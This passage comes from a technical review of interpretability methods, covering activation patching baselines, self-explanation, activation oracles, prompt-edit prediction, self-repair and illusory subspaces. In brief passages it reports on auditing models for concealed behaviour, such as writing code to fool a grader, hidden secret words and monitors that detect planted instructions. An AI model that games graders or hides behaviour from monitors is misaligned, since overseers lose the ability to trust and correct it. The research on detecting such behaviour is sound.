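| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained without the activation | 59.9 | 76.5 |
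| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained without the activation | 45.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 31.4 |

Training raises exact match for Qwen from 5.0% to 64.0%, but the untrained model is a very easy baseline to beat because it has had no practice with vectors inserted among its words. The explainer trained without the activation is a much better comparison. It reached 59.9%, so the activation contributed only about 4 percentage points for Qwen, and it contributed about 3 for Llama.

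Removing the layer or the token from the question also had little effect. Qwen scored 65.0% without the layer and 63.9% without the token. Location may still matter, because the explainer can recover it from the vector. When Li and colleagues trained Llama to name the layer block and token from the prompt and the vector, it was right 98.7% of the time.

Exact-match scores also need to be compared with a simple baseline. Llama's output stayed the same in 2,757 of 5,600 test rows, or 49.2%. An explainer that always replied "unchanged" and named the original answer correctly would therefore score 49.2%, slightly more than the trained explainer's 48.6%. It would need to know how Llama completes the prompt, but nothing about patching. Macro F1 makes this strategy easier to detect, because always replying "unchanged" scores only 33.0.

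### How far location alone goes

An explainer can also take a shortcut to a good macro F1 score by learning which patch locations usually matter, because much of the link between a patch's location and its outcome remained after rebalancing the dataset.

For Llama, guessing the more common training label at each location amounts to this lookup table:

| Patched token | Layers 0–7 | Layers 8–15 | Layers 16–23 | Layers 24–31 |
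|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the subject | changed | changed | changed | unchanged |
| Relation | changed | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Original answer in the list | changed | changed | changed | unchanged |
| Any other answer in the list | unchanged | unchanged | changed | changed |

The last row treats the counterfactual answer ("Italy") like the other wrong options, since the explainer isn't told which option it is.

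The lookup table is right on 4,175 of the 5,600 test rows, or 74.6%. Its macro F1 depends on the precision and recall for each label. For "changed", precision is the share of rows predicted to change that did change, and recall is the share of changed rows that the table predicted would change. The F1 for each label is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Label | Test rows | Correctly predicted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
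|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 2,843 | 2,444 | 70.4% | 86.0% | 77.4 |
| Unchanged | 2,757 | 1,731 | 81.3% | 62.8% | 70.8 |

The 16-entry table has a macro F1, the average of its two F1 scores, of 74.1. The Llama explainer, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, scored 73.9 without the activation and 77.5 with it. So the table does as well as the explainer without the activation, and the activation adds about 3.5 points. That gain is probably real, since each score has a standard error of 0.6, but it is far smaller than the gap between 77.5 and the untrained model's 31.4.

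The published row counts cover only the token types listed above, so the rule can't be scored on other tokens, such as those in the instruction to reply with one of the options. Probably few rows involve those tokens, since the standard error of 0.7 points that Li and colleagues report for exact match corresponds to a test set of about 5,600 rows. They published no row counts by token type for Qwen.

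The rule also doesn't predict the new answer, which is the harder half of the task. It could be extended to give the original answer when it predicts no change, and a random choice among the other five options when it predicts a change. Its exact match would then be about 40%, assuming the new answer is always one of those five. The explainer without the activation scored 45.2%, so it had learned something beyond location, presumably from the wording of the prompt.

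### Do models explain themselves better than others do?

Li and colleagues designed these experiments to test what they call the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained on the same task. Their patching results fit the hypothesis. Qwen scored 64.0% at explaining Qwen's computations, compared with 54.1% for Llama, and Llama scored 48.6% at explaining Llama's computations, compared with 41.7% for Qwen.

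However, most of the first gap remains when the activation is removed. Qwen without the activation scored 59.9%, still well ahead of Llama with it. The same happened with Llama as the target, where the scores were 45.2% and 41.7%. This is probably because every correct reply names an answer given by the target, and an explainer that started as a copy of the target can often produce the original answer just by completing the prompt. This advantage comes from sharing the target's behaviour and doesn't require reading its internal states.

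The experiment with hints supports this interpretation. In this task, which involves no activations, the explainer predicts whether the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a planted hint were removed. Qwen scored 83.4% at predicting itself and Llama scored 58.1% at predicting Qwen, a much larger gap than for patching. Qwen can predict its own answer without the hint by, in effect, answering the question.

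A second explanation is that another model's activations are in an unfamiliar format. Li and colleagues also trained explainers to describe what a vector in Llama-3.1-8B represents, and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted where the vector would be active. A 70-billion-parameter Llama received the vectors through a linear map between the two models. For ordinary activations, it scored 12.6 when the map was initialized randomly and 33.8 when they first trained the map to match the two models' activations. Llama-3-8B, the release before the target, scored 49.3, almost the same as the target's own 49.7. So what looks like self-knowledge may partly be a compatible activation format, which a closely related model can share.

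Other studies disagree about whether the advantage exists. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their answers, and other models used the explanations to predict how the first models would answer related questions. A model's own explanation helped more than one from a different model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for fine-tuned explainers, and concluded that an explainer's general capability mattered at least as much as whether it was the model being explained. Neither study used patching, so they can't settle whether models are better at predicting the effects of patching their own activations.

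Patching can also test self-explanations more directly. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say whether removing a hint would change its answer, while keeping its other behaviour close to the original. They then patched activations at many layers and tokens and measured each patch's effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in a model trained without the constraint on its behaviour.

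Guo and colleagues conclude that the same activations are used for answering and explaining. The correlation shows that the same places matter for both, but some of that overlap is expected, since any two tasks that depend on the same question will rely on the tokens that differ between the prompts. The 0.527 is a rough guide to how much correlation can arise without the close link Guo and colleagues were looking for. Unlike predicting the outcomes of patches, this experiment shows that the explanation itself responds to the intervention.

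### Answers reconstructed from the prompt

Li and colleagues' explainers receive the original prompt, so it isn't surprising that they can do a lot without the activation. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer free-form questions about another model's activations, seem to avoid this problem because they usually work without that model's prompt. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle's own prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, and the activations are inserted at the placeholders.

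At an early layer, the oracle's own activation r at each placeholder is replaced by

r + s‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

where h is the activation from the target model, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and s is a strength setting, normally 1. The target's activation therefore contributes its direction, scaled to a length that the oracle can handle.

But activations contain a lot of information about the input text. Suppose an oracle receives the activation at "of" in "Paris is the capital of" and is asked which country the target model will name. It could detect "Paris" in the activation and supply "France" from its own knowledge. It would then give the same answer even if the target model had never learned the fact. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues call this problem text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026).

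In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that a model given only the text can match or beat LIT, an earlier method for explaining a model's activations in words. The questions included which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LIT averaged 64% over six sets of questions, and the same model given only the text also scored 64%. With a model from Mistral, LIT scored 61% and the text-only version scored 68%.

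They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. This method scored 82% on currencies, compared with 79% for LIT, and 76% on athletes' sports, compared with 84% for LIT. The activations therefore hold enough of the prompt's text to account for most of LIT's performance on these questions.

Their clearest test uses invented people. They taught facts about these people, such as their favourite foods and sports, to the model that answers the questions but not to the target model. A tool that faithfully read the target's activations should have failed completely. LIT instead gave the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time. It must have got the person's name from the activation and the food from what the answering model had been taught. When only the target had learned about a set of invented people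 with invented attributes, LIT scored zero on every question.

Bauer and colleagues released AObench in June 2026 to test oracles in ways that are harder to pass by reconstructing text. One test takes activations from identical tokens that follow different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ appropriately. An oracle can't pass this test using only those tokens, but it might still pass through text inversion, because the activations also contain information about earlier words that it could reconstruct.

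Another AObench task tests whether an oracle can explain why a model is about to revise its reasoning. An oracle for Qwen3-8B scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 tokens. The second score was better than Qwen3-8B's own score when asked the same question with the full text, but only the oracle had been trained for the task, so the gain may not come from the activations. The most important comparison is with a model trained on the same task with the text in place of the activations. Bauer and colleagues trained one early in the project, and it performed about as well as the oracle, though they ran this comparison only once and don't regard it as strong evidence.

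Oracles can recover information that isn't in the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested them on models that had learned a secret word in training but never wrote it. The prompts didn't contain the word either, so an oracle had to get it from the activations or guess. Four oracles named the word in 17% to 65% of cases, compared with the 5% expected from guessing among the 20 possible words.

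An oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the target model doesn't represent it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word, expecting the oracles to get better at finding it. In one setting, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, while oracles trained on the model with the same secret named it 35% of the time. The word was still detectable inside those oracles, but they had learned not to output it.

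### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

The largest comparison with a text-only baseline is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The study uses CHIVE, the system described earlier, to edit prompts instead of patching activations.

In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function, randomNum(max, min). It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names were causing it.

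Karvonen and colleagues turn each edit into a claim that the change would affect the behaviour. They count the claim as true if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, count it as false if the edit moved it by at most 15, and leave out everything in between. The gap is useful because 30 responses give only a rough frequency. If the true rate is near 50%, the difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 13 points.

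A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. The first was an activation oracle. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in words without needing a question. The third, a sparse autoencoder, splits an activation into features, each with a short description. The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

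| What the predictor had | AUROC on 1,294 claims |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

No tool helped. The result was similar with Qwen3-8B as the target, with GPT-5.5 as the predictor, and with more tool calls or token positions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, the natural-language autoencoder lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654.

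The predictor used the tools, but their outputs helped it on some claims and misled it on others. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, because the tool made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't matter. The tool's descriptions usually mentioned the edited feature and the behaviour, both of which were already visible in the conversation, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

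Karvonen and colleagues did not allow the predictor to use activation patching. Their ground truth is the result of an intervention on the prompt, so intervening on the activations would come close to running the experiment itself. For the same reason, CHIVE's results don't measure how well a tool predicts the effects of patches. A tool could predict exactly which activations matter and still not help anyone predict what happens when a parameter is renamed.

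In a post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the tools might be more useful in practice. Most behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as coding mistakes. Anthropic audits its own models for more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may leave clearer traces in the activations. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it recognised that it was concealing something, which isn't a question about a prompt edit. They may also focus on the few tool outputs that are unusually specific, while CHIVE averages over all of them.

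The paper adds that these tools had done well on models fine-tuned to hide an unusual behaviour. In those models, a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt can show up in the activations and reveal that behaviour. In CHIVE, the cause is normally already in the prompt.

These are good reasons not to judge the tools in general by this result, but they don't show that the tools work elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues say much the same, and advise treating causal claims based on the tools' outputs as only suggestive. They also note that most published audits don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is unclear how much the tools contributed.

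The tools are also changing quickly. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended natural-language autoencoders to use several layers and positions at once. The extended versions did better on tests such as detecting whether a hint had misled a model, but longer training made some results worse.

CHIVE provides another test of self-explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same pair that Li and colleagues compared, on 23,944 claims about one of the two models, the target. Whichever model was the target, the other predicted the effects of edits as well as the target did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage in explaining itself may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear when the behaviours are this varied.

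### The baselines a test needs

A good baseline gives the explainer everything except the thing whose value is in question. For patching records, that means at least four comparisons:

- A lookup table of locations, fitted on the training rows. It also helps to report results for each location separately. When the patched token was part of the relation and the block was layers 0–7, the output changed in 397 of Llama's test rows and stayed the same in 294, so the lookup table is right only 57% of the time. A much higher score there would be good evidence that an explainer uses more than location.
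- The same explainer, trained on the same rows without the activation. Using an untrained model would mix up the value of the activation with the value of practice.
- The same explainer with the counterfactual prompt as text in place of the activation. A vector from the Rome run may simply reveal that the other city was Rome, which makes "Italy" the obvious new answer. The ablations of Li and colleagues don't include this comparison.
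- For claims about self-explanation, both explainers with and without the activation. With Qwen as the target, Li and colleagues report 64.0% and 59.9% for Qwen, but only the score with the activation, 54.1%, for Llama. If Llama scored 50% without it, the activation would be worth about 4 points to either model, and there would be no sign that Qwen reads its own activations better.

Patching records also let researchers hold the text and location constant. For example, they can patch the Paris prompt at the same place with vectors from prompts about Rome, Madrid, London and Cairo. If the answer changes to Italy, Spain, the UK and Egypt, an explainer without the vector gets the same question four times. If it always gives the same reply to the same question, it can be right at most once, or 25% of the time. Any accuracy above 25% must come from the vector, but the third baseline is still needed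 to check whether the vector only reveals the name of the city.

Another approach keeps the text but changes the computation. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to detect when a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the model's internal states from the original run, while others used states from a rerun with the same words but different formatting. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.96 with the original states and 0.95 with the reformatted ones. Across all models and tasks, the original states beat the best alternative by at most 0.014.

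The advantage was larger on prompts where a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour. The general meaning of these prompts is a poor predictor of what the model did, so averaging them with easier prompts can hide the benefit of using activations.

Oldfield and colleagues also checked that their monitors could read activations. They added a random vector to the model's internal state, with either a positive or negative sign, and trained the monitors to identify the sign. The monitors succeeded even though the text contained no clue to the sign. Any test in which activations appear to add nothing needs a check like this, because the explainer may be unable to use them.

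## When does a measured effect misstate what a component does?

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each carry "Paris" to the final position, and either one is enough to make the model answer "France". A researcher replaces A's activation with its value from the Rome run. The answer doesn't change, because B still carries "Paris". Replacing only B doesn't change it either. Both effects are correctly measured as 0, but they make it look as if neither head matters.

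Copying in the other direction gives the opposite result. If the researcher runs the model on the Rome prompt and copies in A's activation from the Paris run, the model answers "France". Copying in B's activation has the same effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda call the first experiment noising and the second denoising. They compare this OR arrangement with an AND, in which the model needs both components:

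| Patch | OR: either head is enough | AND: both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noising: replace one head in the Paris run | "France" stays | "France" is lost |
| Noising: replace both heads | "France" is lost | "France" is lost |
| Denoising: restore one head in the Rome run | "France" returns | no change |
| Denoising: restore both heads | "France" returns | "France" returns |

Noising tests whether an activation is necessary for the answer, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone (an OR), noising one head at a time misses both, because the other head still produces the answer. Denoising one head at a time misses both when the answer requires them together (an AND). A dataset with only one patching direction therefore can't distinguish an irrelevant component from one that is part of the combination that direction misses.

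The same problem appears in a milder form when effects are partial, as real effects usually are. Suppose two heads feed a neuron whose output levels off. Replacing one of them might then have a normalised effect of 0.05. If the heads are the only route to the answer, restoring the other head in the Rome run has an effect of 0.95, because both experiments end in the same state, with one head from each run, and so their effects add up to 1.

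Whether a circuit is an OR or an AND also depends on which answer the researcher tracks. If the model outputs "France" when at least one of two heads carries "Paris", it outputs "Italy" only when both carry "Rome". The same heads therefore form an OR for "France" and an AND for "Italy". For prompt pairs like this one, using each prompt as both the source and the target of the patch tests both directions, but doubles the number of patched runs.

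Denoising can also miss components that a circuit needs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". With random words as the counterfactual, noising finds the head, the neuron and the encodings of both words, but denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's restored activation already contains the result of everything before it, so a denoising effect of 1 doesn't mean that the neuron produces the answer alone.

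### Backup heads

In GPT-2 small, some heads partly take over copying the correct name to the output when the main name movers are disabled. Wang and colleagues called them backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one of these heads puts 0.29 of its attention on the correct name in the intact model but directly adds only 0.07 to the logit difference between the names. After the main name movers are removed, it adds 0.21, while a randomly chosen head stays near zero.

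When a model has a backup name mover head, patching one head at a time can understate the importance of both the backup and the main name movers. The backup looks unimportant because it contributes little in the intact model, and the main name movers look less important than they are because the backup makes up for part of their loss.

McGrath and colleagues named this behaviour the Hydra effect in 2023. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the McGrath team's finding that other components made up for about 70% of the missing component's contribution. At that rate, a component that adds 2 logits would have a measured effect of 0.6 logits. It would still be visible in a sweep, but could rank below a component that adds 1 logit and has no backup.

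The general term for this is self-repair. In a 2024 study, Rushing and Nanda found neurons in late MLP layers that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when the head is removed. They attributed part of self-repair to the rescaling of the residual stream, and concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

### A backup or a counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a single explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that many components that seem to compensate for an ablation are counterweights that always oppose the main signal. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, so the output recovers a little.

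An experiment that only compares "intact" with "removed" cannot distinguish a component that acts as a counterweight from a backup that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal in steps. They had models judge true and false statements that differed only in the asserted fact. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons (the "core") accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

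They set the core neuron's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint between its values on the two prompts and Δ is the value on the counterfactual prompt minus the value on the original. A dose of λ = 1 leaves the original value in place, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is an ordinary patch. If the neuron's value is 6 on the original prompt and 2 on the counterfactual, then m = 4 and Δ = −4. Setting the neuron to zero, a common way of removing a component, gives λ = −2. That goes well past the counterfactual value, so two studies that "remove" the same neuron in different ways may be applying very different doses.

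An emergency backup should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and the slope γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 neurons and other directions downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of the response range. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

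The doses of ½ and −½ lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might have predicted the responses at those doses about as well. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words about truth, so the share of counterweights may differ among other components. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined.

Suppose the core contributes +5 to the score in the original run and −5 in the counterfactual run, while a counterweight contributes −2 and +2. The total scores are +3 and −3, so patching the core changes the score by 6, although the core's own contribution changes by 10. The measured 6 is the correct total effect, but reading it as the core's direct contribution would be a mistake. Because everything is linear, noising and denoising both give 6. A backup that switches on only when the core fails would normally make the noising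 effect smaller than the denoising effect, so recording both directions can help distinguish a backup from a counterweight.

Both kinds of response may occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. These heads bring in information from earlier in the prompt. By the tenth removal, heads that normally suppress the copied token had lost almost all of their suppression, as the counterweight account predicts, and the net contribution of the backup heads had increased. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce that increase, so the backup heads weren't simply reacting to the loss of a direct signal.

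Ahmad and colleagues used GPT-2 small and models from 2024, and Pythia is older than the 2024 models. These results don't show how strongly models from 2025 and 2026 repair themselves, or whether the proportion is close to McGrath and colleagues' 0.7.

### Causes that single patches miss

Mueller connects these cases to old problems in the philosophy of causation. In a standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without one of the rocks, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause.

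If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Mueller compares backup heads to this case, known as preemption. Preemption is easier to handle than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the components already found and search again. With overdetermination, there is no obvious component to remove first, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

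Mueller noted in 2024 that overdetermination had not yet been demonstrated in large language models. Several components usually add to an effect, so each still has a measurable share. But he objects to treating a few missed components as acceptable, because if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single patches will systematically miss those kinds and bias the resulting picture of the model.

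His other argument is that the first event in a chain of causes need not be a cause of the last. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger.

A component can change other components and still have no measured effect on the output, because the changes cancel. Suppose component A raises the activation of B by 2, and B adds 1 logit for each unit. A also raises the activation of C by 2, and C subtracts 1 logit for each unit. Patching B changes the score by 2, but patching A changes it by 0. A dataset of effects on the output would include B but not show that A raised B's activation.

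Mueller found a real case in the very small model Pythia-70M. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item, but the circuit showed nothing feeding into that feature. When he repeated the search using the feature's own activation as the score instead of the logit difference, he found a chain from features that respond to particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

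A patching dataset can use the same remedy by adding a column for the change in a later component. Choosing that component is difficult because almost everything in a network affects something downstream. Mueller's new circuit also included features for numbers in citations, which may reflect his particular texts more than how the model continues a list. He suggests using more varied prompts to filter out such components and recommends patching in both directions to find more of the redundant components.

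### States that no prompt produces

Every argument so far depends on the patched model still working normally. But a patch can create a combination of values that never occurs on any prompt, and later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to their usual role.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use geometry to explain why patching can produce unnatural activations. Suppose that a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both natural points, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle. With enough such swaps, some results will fall outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

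Moving an activation outside its natural distribution is often harmless. If the next layer does not respond to the direction in which the activation moved, nothing downstream changes. The move is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output once the intervention turns it on.

They built a small network to demonstrate it. The network reports class A if the sum of three units is above zero. Instead of swapping activations, the intervention adds the average difference between the two classes to each class B activation:

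| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second class A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either class B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B input, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B input, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changes the output for both class B inputs to class A, as a researcher would hope. But for the first input, the change happens only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, and a researcher couldn't tell this from the output alone.

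Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods on language models and found that all of them moved activations away from the natural distribution. None of the three simply swaps a whole activation, as most patching datasets do. A whole swap inserts a vector that occurred in a real run, but its combination with the rest of the original run may be new. In the Paris example, a patch in the middle layers can put "Rome" at the first position when information about "Paris" has already reached later positions.

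Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that patching moved Gemma 3's activations far outside their usual range. The patched activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the unpatched ones and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, and activations for different questions varied by roughly as much. The more convincing evidence is that patches at a control token moved the activations about as far as patches at the line break after the answer, but only those at the line break strongly affected the model's stated confidence. If patching had caused general disruption, patches at both positions would probably have affected confidence.

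Small distances can't rule out hidden pathways, though. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted such pathways in four pretrained models, the largest being Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit had a threshold above the highest value any test prompt produced, so it stayed inactive until an intervention pushed the model past that threshold. Switching the units off then showed whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

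On a task with the pronouns "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation identified these false successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, depending on the model and the type of pathway. These scores are below 0.5, so the false successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. On a task about verb agreement, its AUROC was at most 0.62.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test further downstream. They reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it takes on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer shrinks, that preference depended on unusual activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When the pathways used 128 neurons and kept each one within its range, so that only the combination of values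 was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. No version of the test reliably detected such combinations.

### Patching a single direction

Information in a language model often lies along a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore sometimes patch only that direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

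original + (p′ − p)v

where p and p′ measure how far the original and counterfactual activations extend along v. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by gradient descent, adjusting it until the patch changes the answer as intended.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that such a patch can succeed in a component that has almost no role in the task. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2 × the second unit + the third. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is connected but dormant, because it is always 0. These are the results of patching from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1:

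| What the patch replaces | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the first or second unit alone doesn't change the output, but patching the direction between them works perfectly. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit. This sets the second unit to 2, a value it never takes on a natural input, which changes the output.

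MLP layers offer plenty of room for the same effect. In GPT-2 small, each one converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no influence on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that tells the model which of two names came first in a sentence. They measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed, with 100% meaning that the two names end up equally likely on average:

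| What the patch replaces | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches give similar results. In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly helps the model give the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They concluded that such directions exist because of a layer's position in the network, regardless of what the layer has learned.

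They found the same pattern with facts. From the first 1,000 entries in CounterFact, they kept those that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly and sampled 40 pairs covering eight relations, such as the location of a landmark. For each pair, DAS searched the MLP activations at the subject's last token for a direction that would make the model give the other fact's answer, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. Patching along these directions often changed the answer. Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP activation barely changed the logit difference.

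### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, accept that these directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They see the directions as facts about how a network represents information, which a good method should find.

Their main technical objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that everyone considers genuine. In the copying network, only the part of a direction that lies along (0, 2, 1) can affect the output. For the third unit, (0, 0, 1), this part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit looks like an illusion too.

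That result depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1, and they expect this to make the loss larger. Working through the arithmetic shows that it removes the loss:

| Direction | Whole direction | Connected part, original length | Connected part, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between the first and second units | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

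Neither version of the test separates the genuine direction from the supposed illusion. The network has a single output, so the connected parts of all directions that affect it differ only in length. The copying network therefore gives neither side good evidence about the test. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden units makes the supposed illusion look like the genuine direction.

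Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the experiments. Patching the MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They add that lowering the probability of a name from 50.5% to 50.25% would also remove about half of the logit difference. That is true, but the logit difference here averaged about 3.5, far from a tie. The patch therefore removed roughly 1.6 logits, which is a lot for one component in a task that several components share.

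Wu and colleagues' criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. The experiment trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction only had to produce one known answer, and many directions can probably do that. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on new ones. Their criticism makes the 40 pairs weaker evidence about how DAS behaves when researchers use it properly. It doesn't apply to the name experiment, which tested on new names and sentence templates.

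Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and also changed about 4% of the answers by patching in the MLP and 70% by patching in the residual stream, so the disagreement is only about what the MLP direction means. The layer might contain two real signals that cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their argument implies that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components has such a direction, and it would be surprising if all of those layers contained signals that cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights also supports their view. But neither side has a definition of the true mechanism that would settle the question.

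Liu and Chen could partly test this because they planted pathways in their models and knew which mechanism was genuine. When they trained DAS on models whose planted pathways pushed neurons out of their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mostly on those pathways. So optimising a direction for its effect on the output favours hidden pathways when they exist.

They found much less evidence of such routes in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neuron activations outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for verb agreement at the final token, but only when they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These experiments patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues also expect fewer illusions, so the low figures don't show whether illusions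 are common in MLP layers.

### Whole activations

The dispute has little bearing on records of patches that replace a whole activation, because the supposed illusion needs a patch that changes one direction and leaves the others as they were. In the copying network, replacing all three units gives (5, 0, 5), a state that a real input produces, and the dormant unit stays at 0. In the two language models, replacing the whole MLP activation had almost none of the effect that patching the selected directions had.

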